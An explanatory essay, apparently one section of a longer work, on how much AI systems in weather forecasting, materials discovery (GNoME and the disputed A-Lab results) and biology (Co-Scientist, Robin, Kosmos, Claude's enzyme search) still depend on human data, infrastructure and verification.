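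AIFS needs all of this at every run. *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes the operational version as having a "hard dependency on 4D-Var". AIFS is also sensitive to changes in the analysis. When ECMWF tested the first version of AIFS on analyses from its upgraded 2026 physics system, errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20% (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). The developers had to train the network further on samples of the new analyses, which removed the problem except for a small loss of accuracy in the Arctic.

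### Accuracy against the physics-based forecast

The early results are now mainly of historical interest. *GraphCast* (2022) reported that its model produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate operational single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 test measures. GenCast later outperformed ENS, the ensemble forecast run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

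ECMWF began running the single-forecast version of AIFS operationally on 25 February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) notes that staff support this version around the clock, alongside the physics-based system. The ensemble version followed on 1 July. ECMWF (2025) reported that the ensemble version outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20% for some, though at a lower resolution. According to *Beyond Resolution* (2025), AIFS produces a ten-day forecast within minutes once the analysis is ready, and uses about a thousandth of the energy of a conventional system. ECMWF introduced the second version of AIFS on 12 May 2026 and stopped its experimental runs of GraphCast and other outside models.

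Google's WeatherNext 3 is also in operational use. It starts from two analyses but adds hourly satellite images, because the newest analysis is always between 6 and 12 hours old. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, trained a version on data through 2023 and tested it on all of 2024. They withheld 5% of land weather stations from training to test its predictions in places it had not learned from. At short range, its CRPS for temperature at these stations was up to 40% lower than ENS's.

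Rasp and colleagues also compared the live forecasts of WeatherNext 3 and the second AIFS ensemble from 1 July to 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 scored about 10% better in the first week on conditions above the surface. Small differences mean little, because the test was short and each model was scored against a slightly different version of ECMWF's analysis.

WeatherNext 3 was released a little more than a year after its predecessor and could forecast about six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Physics-based forecasting has traditionally gained about a day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. The AI models were therefore improving about twice as fast, though they still depended on the physics-based system for their starting states.

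### Forecasting without an analysis

Several groups have tried to remove that dependence. Aardvark Weather, which Vaughan, Markou and colleagues (2024) describe in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, replaced assimilation, forecasting and the final adjustment to local conditions with neural networks. It produced a forecast in about one second on four GPUs, whereas HRES needed about 1,000 node-hours (hours of work by one supercomputer node) for assimilation and forecasting. Aardvark used only about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems. But Vaughan and colleagues still needed ERA5 to train it, because many instruments have short records.

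In a test on 2018 weather, Aardvark beat the main American global forecast on several variables. It overtook HRES only at longer range, from day five for humidity and day eight for temperature in the lower atmosphere. For the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface (about 5.5 km up), a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns, its errors were larger than those of both physics models for the first eight days. Aardvark's grid was also much coarser, with points roughly 150 km apart.

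Gupta and colleagues warn that such comparisons can make AI systems look better than they are. Some networks score well at long range by blurring their forecasts. In *Huracan* (2025), an ensemble that starts from observations did as well as or better than ENS on most measures, but each system was scored against its own analysis. Gupta and colleagues calculate that scoring this way can give the system with the blurrier analysis an apparent advantage of a day of accuracy.

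To avoid these problems, they built a network, HealDA, that replaces only the assimilation step, and gave its analyses to three existing AI forecasting models without retraining them. HealDA makes an analysis in under a second on one GPU. The resulting forecasts were as accurate as forecasts from ERA5 made about 12 to 24 hours further ahead. The loss follows from the way errors grow in a chaotic atmosphere:

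error after time t ≈ starting error × e^((λ + δ)t)

Here λ is the rate at which the atmosphere amplifies small errors, and δ is the extra growth caused by faults in the forecasting model. Errors double roughly every day, so doubling the starting error should shorten the useful forecast by about a day. For the 500 hPa height, HealDA's analyses differed from ERA5 by about twice as much as the analyses used for HRES.

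FuXiWeather2, from a Shanghai team, came closer. It makes its own analyses in a continuous cycle, using its previous forecast as the background. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FuXiWeather2* that the system beat HRES on 91% of measures in a test covering July 2023 to June 2024. It runs without a physics model, but its training used ERA5 and simulated readings for satellite instruments with too little history. It produces a single forecast, and its training penalised average errors over several steps, which may have encouraged some of the blurring that Gupta and colleagues describe.

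ECMWF's GraphDOP also does without ERA5. It learns to predict the next set of observations from the previous set, without receiving a full map of the atmosphere. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared it with ECMWF's physics model for June 2022 in *AI-DOP*, using measurements as the reference. Above the surface in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics, the two were about equally accurate for 24 to 36 hours, after which the physics model was more accurate. Near the surface, GraphDOP's temperature error started at 1.8 °C, compared with 2.4 °C for the physics model at the same resolution, and stayed lower until day four. Errors were higher in winter months.

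By November 2026 ECMWF was running related models in real time every day. They need no analysis, but their data come from the same system that collects and prepares observations for 4D-Var (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) cautions that relying on observations alone would make forecasts more vulnerable to interruptions and to changes in instrument calibration. These systems can avoid much of the physics-based computing, but they still depend on instruments and the people who maintain them.

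### Who pays for the inputs

Space agencies build and run the satellites, and ECMWF gives ERA5 away, so a developer pays mainly for computing and staff. The computing can be modest. The low-resolution model in *Otter Weather* (Diaconu, Markou and colleagues, 2026) needs about a hundredth as much as the most demanding designs.

As with the protein archive, only part of the cost of the satellites and ERA5 can fairly be attributed to AI. A 2024 study cited in ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) conservatively estimated that ERA5 is worth more than €1 billion a year to society. That estimate covers the benefits to all users, so it can't be used to work out what ERA5 cost to make or how much of its value comes from AI forecasting.

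### Why the dependence has not slowed improvement

By the removal test, these systems depend entirely on observations, since none could make a useful forecast without them. Losing only some observations does much less damage. During long gaps in the satellite data HealDA used for 2022, its errors rose by only 5–10% for most variables. A conventional system might lose even less accuracy, because its background forecast carries information forward from earlier observations.

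Developers can check each forecast within days at almost no extra cost, because the measurements that start tomorrow's forecast also show whether last week's was right. They can also test a new model on any past year left out of its training. Each new test of AlphaFold2, by contrast, had to wait for a laboratory to measure a structure. Permanent human work, such as running the observing system, need not be a bottleneck if its results arrive continuously and serve every competing model at once.

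Forecasts of rare events are harder to check. Rasp and colleagues did not score rainfall forecasts above 4 mm in six hours because heavier rain was too rare in their data for reliable results. A model's skill at predicting the worst storms may take years to establish, even if its everyday temperature forecasts are easy to check.

Infrastructure could also matter more as forecasting models improve. Boucher and colleagues cite an estimate by the meteorologist George Craig that better models could add one or two days of useful forecast, while better starting states could add four or five. Improving the starting states may not require more satellites, because ERA5 uses less than 5% of the available observations. Networks that learn directly from observations might extract more from the rest.

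Learned weather models may not have enough historical data to train on. Gupta and colleagues found that HealDA partly memorised its training data, and noted that 20 years of weather contains only about 7,300 days. They recommended more training data, citing a climate model that memorised less when trained on 100 years of simulated weather instead of 10.

Better reconstructions of past weather are also slow to make. ECMWF has begun producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, but doesn't expect to publish the first part until late 2027. Machine learning may shorten this work. In a trial, ECMWF used a network trained on observations to reconstruct 42 years of weather in one working day, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. The reconstruction was coarse, with grid points about 112 km apart, and underestimated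 the strength of hurricanes. ECMWF expects ERA5 and ERA6 to remain the main source of training data.

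## New materials: GNoME and the A-Lab

A new material is harder to check than a weather forecast, which forecasters can compare with new measurements within days. Chemists have to identify what came out of the furnace before they can compare it with the prediction. In the best-known case, an automated laboratory called the A-Lab reported 41 new compounds in 2023. Outside chemists studied the same measurements and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

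GNoME, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted which crystals should be stable. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make predicted compounds. It took its targets from a separate database, the Materials Project, and used DeepMind's predictions only as a cross-check, so its results do not directly test GNoME.

### Predicting which crystals are stable

A crystal is stable if no mixture of other compounds containing the same atoms has a lower energy. Suppose that two elements, A and B, each have an energy of zero, and their only known compound, AB, has an energy of −100 meV per atom (a meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt). The alternative to a candidate crystal A₃B is a mixture of A and AB with half the atoms in each, which has an energy of −50 meV per atom. A₃B should be stable if its calculated energy is −60, but at −40 it should tend to break down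 into A and AB.

Whether a candidate material is predicted to be stable depends on the list of competing compounds and their calculated energies, and people built the sources for both. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) has about 200,000 entries, mostly from laboratory measurements. The energies come from density functional theory, an approximate form of quantum mechanics that physicists and chemists developed over decades. An error in the energy of one competing compound can make an unstable candidate look stable. This probably happened with La₅Mn₅O₁₆, which the A-Lab failed to make. In the calculations, the competing compound LaMnO₃ was highly unstable, although chemists make it routinely.

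Kohli (2026) reports in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* that GNoME learned from about 20,000 stable materials known from experiments and another 28,000 found by conventional computing. It approximates quantum-mechanical calculations with much less computation. GNoME proposed 2.2 million new crystals and rated about 380,000 of them as the most stable. Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, puts this at 800 years of progress but says laboratories still have to make and test the most promising candidates.

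### How the A-Lab makes a compound

To choose the targets in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) started with Materials Project entries that were stable or nearly stable and had no counterpart in the ICSD. They excluded materials containing radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, as well as sulfides and other materials that are difficult to handle. Software then removed compounds that would react with air, which left 146. The team chose 57 whose ingredients it could easily get.

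For each target, a model searches 33,343 recipes that software extracted from 24,304 published papers. It adapts the ingredients used for similar materials, and a second model suggests a heating temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and put it in an X-ray machine. An eight-minute scan gives a pattern of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged.

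A neural network then identifies the compounds that best explain the pattern, and another program refines the fit and estimates how much of each compound is present. If the target makes up more than half of the product, the laboratory moves on to another target. Otherwise, an algorithm works out which ingredients reacted with each other and proposes a new recipe that avoids the failed reaction path.

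This worked well for CaFe₂P₂O₉. The ingredients in the early recipes formed two simpler phosphates, which left only 8 meV per atom of energy to drive the final reaction. The algorithm found ingredients that reacted by another route and left 77 meV per atom, and the resulting product was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

Of the 36 compounds that the corrected paper counts as made, 30 came from recipes based on published ones. Chemists had therefore already done much of the planning in the 24,304 papers that those recipes drew on. Choosing ingredients remained difficult, however. Only 30% of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their targets.

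### The claim and the re-analysis

The paper first appeared in November 2023 as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. It reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days of continuous work. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, told Popular Science, in *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*, that a chemist working by hand sometimes makes a new compound in two weeks and sometimes has nothing after six months.

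In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published X-ray patterns for the 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab team had made with manual help. They agreed that three were the predicted compounds, but other researchers had already reported all three, so they found no new materials.

For half of the products that the paper classed as full successes, the fit to the X-ray pattern was too poor to prove much. For two-thirds, the pattern did not distinguish the predicted compound from a known one with the same elements arranged less regularly. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which lowered the quality of the data, and they do not claim their own fits are definitive. But they argue that anyone who reports a new material must show that it fits the pattern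 better than the known materials likely to form from the same ingredients.

### The missing peak in Mg₃NiO₄

Mg₃NiO₄ is a simple example of the most common error. The predicted crystal has the same layout as table salt, with oxygen in place of chlorine and metals in place of sodium. Nickel and magnesium have separate positions. Layers in which the metal atoms are half nickel and half magnesium alternate with layers in which they are all magnesium. In the less regular alternative, the two metals are spread randomly over the same positions.

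X-rays can distinguish the two. At an angle of about 21.1°, the waves from neighbouring layers are exactly out of step, so one layer's contribution subtracts from the next. The oxygen cancels because every layer has the same amount. If Ni and Mg stand for how strongly an atom of each metal scatters X-rays, the height of the peak at this angle is proportional to:

[(Ni + Mg) − (Mg + Mg)]² = (Ni − Mg)²

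Nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium has 12, so nickel scatters X-rays much more strongly and the predicted crystal should produce a peak. In the random crystal, all the layers are the same on average, so the waves cancel and there is no peak.

Leeman and colleagues saw no peak there. They also noticed that the structure file supplied with the paper had the metals mixed at random, although the paper claimed the ordered crystal. The size of the crystal's repeating unit supported their reading. Each edge measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The A-Lab's product measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the magnesium oxide value to the nickel oxide value, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years, and the A-Lab paper's corrected supplement cites a 1992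 report of this exact composition.

Software was only partly responsible for this error, since the team had reground and reheated the powder by hand after the robots' attempt failed. But the same error occurred with Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, which the A-Lab made without such help. In its diffraction pattern, a peak at 18.4° should have been 59% as high as the tallest peak if the magnesium and nickel were ordered as predicted, or 33% if they were mixed. The model the A-Lab accepted made this peak far too high and left another, near 30°, almost entirely unexplained. Researchers had already reported the mixed version in 1995.

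How the software judges a fit helps explain such errors. Szymanski and colleagues trained the fitting program on eight patterns from samples of a single compound, and rewarded it for reducing the overall mismatch between the model and the measurements. One small peak barely changes that total, though it can be the only part of the pattern that shows a chemist whether the metals are ordered.

### The reply and the correction

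The A-Lab's team soon conceded that the system's analysis did not match human standards, but maintained that the system could quickly show that a substance can be made, leaving chemists to improve it. Leeman and colleagues rejected this too, because in at least 40 of the 43 cases the data could equally mean that the predicted compound had not formed.

In 2026 *Nature* published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They replaced the word with "inorganic" in the paper's title. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They then re-analysed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis.

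| Count | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | Targets reported as made | 41 of 58 |
| Outside re-analysis, 2024 | Targets made as predicted | 3 of 58 |
| Outside re-analysis, 2024 | Targets made and new to science | 0 of 58 |
| Correction, 2026 | Targets confirmed, including partly disordered versions | 36 of 57 |

Much of the remaining gap between 3 and 36 comes from differing definitions. Databases like the Materials Project list only ordered crystals, because the calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position. Szymanski and colleagues therefore count a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Leeman and colleagues consider it a different material, since disorder can change how a compound conducts electricity, responds to magnets or speeds up reactions. Their definition is more useful to anyone who picked a candidate for its predicted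 properties, because the prediction was for the ordered crystal.

The corrected supplement also lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related compound for 38 of the 42 targets that the robots or the staff made or may have made, but for only 6 of the 15 that they failed to make. The recipe models had no access to these reports, and chemists may simply have found the easy compounds first. Even so, the A-Lab's 63% success rate is weak evidence of how well it would do with compounds unlike any that people have made.

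The claims about robotics were better supported than those about chemistry. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of laboratory automation, concludes that the record supports the claims that the lab operated automatically and used X-ray results to guide its experiments.

### Whether the GNoME candidates are useful

The same survey also summarises a critique of GNoME by the materials scientists Cheetham and Seshadri, who found little evidence that its candidates were new, credible and useful all at once. Leeman and colleagues checked only a small part of the GNoME database but, as with the A-Lab's targets, found "new" crystals that were ordered versions of known disordered ones. They add that DeepMind's paper on GNoME never mentions this kind of disorder. An ordered version would be a new material if someone could make it, so the main objection is that many of these crystals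 may never form.

DeepMind bases its case for the candidates on their potential uses. Kohli points to 52,000 layered compounds resembling graphene and more than 500 possible lithium-ion conductors for batteries, 25 times as many as researchers had reported before. GNoME's developers also note that other laboratories have since made some of the materials GNoME predicted from a 2021 copy of the ICSD, and Leeman and colleagues accept this as a real success. These results make the predictions more credible, but the graphene and battery figures are still based on calculated properties. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI for inorganic materials, reports that AI had identified millions of stable structures by the time the review was published, but laboratories had made only several hundred.

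In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested how often such predictions are correct. They chose 34 compounds that the Materials Project and two similar databases listed as stable or nearly so, melted the ingredients in an electric arc, and examined the products with X-rays. Only three were previously unreported and had an ordered structure that a database had predicted to be the most stable. A few others came close, such as one with an ordered but slightly less stable structure. Ten had disordered structures related to the predicted ones, and eleven separated into several compounds. Arc melting is only one method, so some of the predicted structures that didn't appear might form under other conditions.

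Three of the 34 were known compounds, which the team discovered only when it searched the literature more thoroughly. One was already in the ICSD, but because of a gap in curation, the Materials Project still labelled it "theoretical".

Other groups' results vary widely. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, none previously reported, and another that made none of 15. The successful team kept to a single chemical family where chemists already had good intuitions about stability. This may explain its success, although the team also calculated the competing energies itself instead of taking them from a database.

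### Automated laboratories in 2026

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab now runs through the night and works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments, while people refine the machines and set the direction of research. Other automated laboratories work with liquids or catalysts. One at North Carolina State University can search hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself, according to *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (NC State, 2026).

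Staff still load the A-Lab's powders, clean its sample holders, and step in when something jams, spills or runs out. The lab sends an alert to a graduate student, who can check its cameras and try to fix the problem remotely. An error halts only the affected station, so the rest of the lab keeps working. Over the first 2,455 samples, which took a year and a half, about 3.9% of operations stopped with an error, and 89% of the errors were mechanical, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples.

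Better robot vision might reduce these interruptions. Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) says that robots in most automated laboratories carry out their movements without checking the result. The paper presents LIRA, a system that uses a vision-language model to spot and correct errors.

As described in 2023, the A-Lab worked in open air, so it could not handle materials that react with oxygen or moisture. Slow reactions held back 11 of the 17 targets it failed to make, and it could not regrind and reheat samples, a standard remedy. It also did not grow single crystals, which give much more reliable structures than powders do. People still do this work in many projects that use AI. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) compared synthesis plans from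 people and language models, but six people made the materials and took the powder measurements, and a seventh measured the single crystals.

The cost of such a laboratory is harder to estimate. Szymanski and colleagues list three robot arms, four furnaces, an X-ray machine and much custom equipment, mostly funded by the US Department of Energy, but give no total. The cost per sample would also depend on how busy the laboratory is. The A-Lab ran about 21 experiments a day during the 17-day campaign, but its 2,455 samples in a year and a half average between four and five a day. Running at about a fifth of the campaign's rate would make the equipment cost per sample about five times as high.

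### Who decides that a material is new

The 17 days of experiments led to more than two years of argument over what they had produced. Most of that time went on publishing and reviewing, so it is not a fair estimate of the share of time that interpretation takes in ordinary work. But the count of new materials fell from 41 to zero without anyone repeating an experiment. Running the robots faster would have produced more X-ray patterns that were just as ambiguous.

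Leeman and colleagues identify two bottlenecks in the field, the quality of the predictions and the analysis of samples. They warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis.

Software could make some of these judgements. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates, from a compound's chemical formula alone, how likely its elements are to share positions. The estimated probability was above 50% for nine of the ten targets that yielded disordered variants of the predicted structure, and 20% or less for all six that formed a predicted structure. The model did not flag most of the targets that separated into several compounds. Such a filter needs very little computation and could have flagged many doubtful targets before synthesis began.

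## Biology: AI agents that propose hypotheses

AlphaFold2, GenCast and GNoME each answer one type of question, which their developers chose in advance. Agents built on large language models can take on less narrowly defined tasks. A biologist describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agents search the literature and propose explanations to test or drugs to try. Some also analyse the results. In the examples below, people did all the laboratory work, but how much other work they did before and after the agents ran varied considerably.

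### How Co-Scientist produces a hypothesis

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents that run on the Gemini language model. A scientist writes a research goal and can add starting ideas or constraints, such as which experimental techniques to use. One agent generates hypotheses by reading papers and simulating debates between scientists. A second criticises the hypotheses, using web searches to compare them with published work. A third ranks them and a fourth revises them. A fifth looks for hypotheses that resemble each other, and a sixth reviews the results as a whole. The cycle then repeats, and the scientist can comment or change its direction along the way.

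The ranking works like a chess league. The system compares hypotheses in a tournament and gives each one an Elo rating, the type of score used for chess players. In the standard formula, the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A hypothesis with a 200-point lead should therefore win about 76% of the time.

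A language model judges the hypotheses, so a hypothesis can get a high rating without being true. Average ratings across 203 research goals rose the longer Co-Scientist ran, but Gottweis and colleagues caution that they have no independent ground truth to check the ratings against.

Biomedical experts also ranked Co-Scientist's answers to 11 problems against those of three ordinary language models. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but this was only slightly better than the 2.5 each system would average if ranked at random. On five-point scales, the experts gave its answers an average of 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

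Laboratory tests are stronger evidence. Gottweis and colleagues report tests in three areas of medicine, and scientists guided the system in all three.

### A finding that one laboratory had kept to itself

The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study how antibiotic resistance spreads. Some of the genes involved travel on mobile pieces of DNA that exploit phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and helps determine which species the phage can infect. The mobile pieces make their own shells but not tails. The team wanted to know how the same family of these mobile pieces came to exist in many species of bacteria.

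The team took most of a decade to work out the answer. The elements use tails from a variety of phages, and a different tail can let them enter a different species. In 2024, before the team had published this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations in order of priority, and the first matched the team's own, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026). Penadés at first suspected that someone had hacked his computer, and wrote to Google, which confirmed that the system had not seen his unpublished work.

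People had supplied a good deal of what Co-Scientist needed. The team had already found the puzzle and stated it clearly in the prompt, which identified the elements and included the question of how they came to exist across species. Penadés's group had also published a paper in 2023 showing that these elements take phage tails. New Scientist reported in 2025 that the researchers had given Co-Scientist this paper, though Gottweis and colleagues describe the background information as minimal. When the group wrote the 2023 paper, they thought that an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist went further by proposing that the elements could use tails from a wider range of phages.

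That was still a useful step, and specialists had taken years to reach it, possibly because they believed in a restriction that turned out to be wrong. An agent that gives less weight to a field's assumptions could help in such cases, though it would presumably also propose many ideas that those assumptions rightly exclude.

Having the hypothesis at the start could certainly have shortened the team's search for an explanation, and Google DeepMind suggests it would have saved them years. But the team would still have needed experiments to show that the first explanation was right, and they would not have known in advance to prefer it to the other four. In this test the experiments were already finished, so the team could check the answer just by reading it.

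The test also used a question that its organisers knew had an answer. A researcher with a new problem does not know whether the available papers contain enough to solve it.

### Drugs for liver fibrosis

Gary Peltz of Stanford University wanted to find existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. This was a harder test than Penadés's because nobody knew the answer beforehand.

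Co-Scientist proposed epigenetic targets, which affect how active genes are without changing the DNA sequence, and drugs that act on them. Experts selected three of its top-ranked targets. Peltz separately chose two drugs based on a literature review and decades of experience. The laboratory then tested the candidates on human liver cells, using liver organoids (small three-dimensional cultures that imitate parts of the organ) for Co-Scientist's drugs.

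Two of Co-Scientist's three drugs reduced fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate. Neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit. One of the successful drugs, vorinostat, already had US approval as a cancer treatment, which would make it easier to try in patients with liver disease.

The comparison involves only five drugs, three of them from Co-Scientist. If the source of a drug made no difference, the two that worked would both be Co-Scientist's 30% of the time, because three of the ten possible pairs contain only its drugs. Peltz is also only one expert, and other experts had helped select Co-Scientist's targets. The result is good evidence that two drugs are worth studying further, but little evidence that Co-Scientist generally chooses better than a specialist.

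### Drugs for leukaemia

Gottweis and colleagues also tested Co-Scientist on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. People first narrowed the search by giving the system a curated list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer. Oncologists then reviewed the 30 top-ranked candidates for this leukaemia and picked five for testing, based on how each drug was likely to affect the disease.

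Three of the five drugs reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. All three already had some supporting evidence, so these results mostly confirmed promising leads. One of them, binimetinib, had done little when given alone in an earlier trial of patients whose leukaemia had resisted treatment or returned. Co-Scientist suggested using it instead in patients who had not yet been treated.

For a stricter test of novelty, the researchers asked for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence of working against the disease. Co-Scientist ranked the candidates without expert feedback, and experts then chose three compounds from the list. Two had little effect. The third, KIRA6, worked on some types of leukaemia cell at very low doses. The table gives the dose that halved the measured effect, in nanomoles per litre, so a lower number means a more potent drug.

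| Cell line | Type | Dose of KIRA6 (nM) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Control without leukaemia | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, so a dose high enough to kill those cancers might harm healthy cells first. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 may work best on leukaemias whose cells resemble stem cells.

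Cell lines can't show how a drug will behave in a patient, who has to absorb it, break it down and tolerate its side effects. Gottweis and colleagues describe their experiments as an early check that cannot replace animal studies or clinical trials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on how to match claims to evidence, similarly argues that results like these support only the claim that Co-Scientist, guided by experts, generated candidates that did well in laboratory cells.

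The oncologists' choices also make the success rates hard to interpret. Four of the eight single drugs tested had a clear effect, but the laboratory did not test the candidates the oncologists rejected. If they were good at spotting weak ideas, they deserve some of the credit. A fairer test would compare their selection with a random sample of Co-Scientist's candidates in the laboratory.

### Robin and Kosmos: agents that also analyse data

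Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results. People run the experiments, and Robin uses the measurements to decide what to propose next.

FutureHouse used Robin to look for new treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. Robin searched the literature, suggested helping the cells behind the retina engulf and remove waste, and proposed testing drugs called ROCK inhibitors to do this. Researchers tested the candidates on cells, a data-analysis agent called Finch interpreted the results, and Robin proposed more drugs for another round. Ripasudil was the most potent drug tested, according to *Robin* (2025).

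Other scientists had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow into the retina. Robin's new step was to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on waste removal. The paper describes this as combining insights that were already in the literature, much as Co-Scientist did in Penadés's test. The experiments confirmed that ripasudil makes cells in a dish take up more waste, but did not test whether it slows the disease.

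The automated analysis still depended on human expertise. *Robin* acknowledges that Finch was "heavily reliant" on specialists to write its prompts. Someone who understood the assay had to explain in advance how to treat the data, and poor instructions could have sent the next round of experiments in the wrong direction. A laboratory can reuse a good prompt for the same type of experiment, so it doesn't have to repeat all of this work for every result.

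Kosmos, a later system from many of the same researchers, works on data that people have already collected. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research objective, and Kosmos alternates between analysing the data and reading papers for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, report that the system reads an average of 1,500 papers and executes an average of 42,000 lines of code per run. Scientists who worked with it estimated that one long run did work that would have taken them about six months.

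Independent scientists checked a sample of statements from Kosmos's reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on the literature, but only 57.9% for those that combined the two into an interpretation. Kosmos was therefore least reliable at turning analyses into scientific claims. A correct calculation can still mislead if the agent misunderstands what a column of data represents or treats a statistically significant pattern as an important one.

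A scientist who receives such a report has to work out which fifth of it is wrong. Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leaders, says in Google DeepMind's essay that one invented claim deep in an output can invalidate the whole output, and that finding the claim can take a specialist. Even if six months of analysis arrives overnight, checking it properly takes longer than reading the summary.

Mitchener and colleagues highlight seven discoveries by Kosmos. Three reproduced findings that people had already supported in manuscripts Kosmos had not accessed during its runs. The other four were new and needed more scrutiny because there was no human result to compare them with.

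### Anthropic's search for new enzymes

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery that involved much less human guidance than the Co-Scientist tests. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) states that Anthropic's Claude model found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had formed a biology research group that spring and built a laboratory for it.

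The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use them to defend against phages, and biologists use them in the laboratory to study genes. Public databases hold billions of protein sequences, many of which nobody has examined. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why these databases are hard to search. Ordinary software retrieves relatives of known systems and sorts them by features that a programmer has specified, so it misses anything unusual in other ways. A human expert can notice such oddities, but there are far too many sequences to read. Yoon and colleagues identify this expert curation as the bottleneck and wanted to find out whether language models could do it.

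Anthropic's scientists gave Claude a single research brief, to look for new reverse transcriptase systems among 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins (Constantin, 2026, *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*). The run lasted 21.5 hours and used 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed the work, and agents could open new tasks as they went. The agents recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review.

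One of these reports came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual phage enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the repeats, checked whether they matched any known system and searched published papers for earlier descriptions. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, in which bacteria store pieces of viral DNA and use RNA copies of them to recognise the same viruses later. But the new system has no CRISPR-associated genes beside it. It consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene of unknown function and 3 to 21 copies of the repeat.

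People then showed in the laboratory that cells copy the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that the system has a function. The team has not shown what that function is, whether the enzyme is active, or whether it acts on those RNAs. Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026), states that "all of the lab work is performed by human scientists."

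The agents took over a lot of curation, reducing about 200,000 enzyme clusters to 19 reports, few enough for a small team to read in full. Other people had already collected the samples, sequenced the DNA and built the databases. People had also decided reverse transcriptases were worth searching for, a sensible choice because these enzymes had already led to useful laboratory tools.

### The dispute over what Claude discovered

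Some biologists objected that Anthropic had called the find a discovery too early. In a widely shared post, Lucas Harrington argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high standard now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI system finds a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

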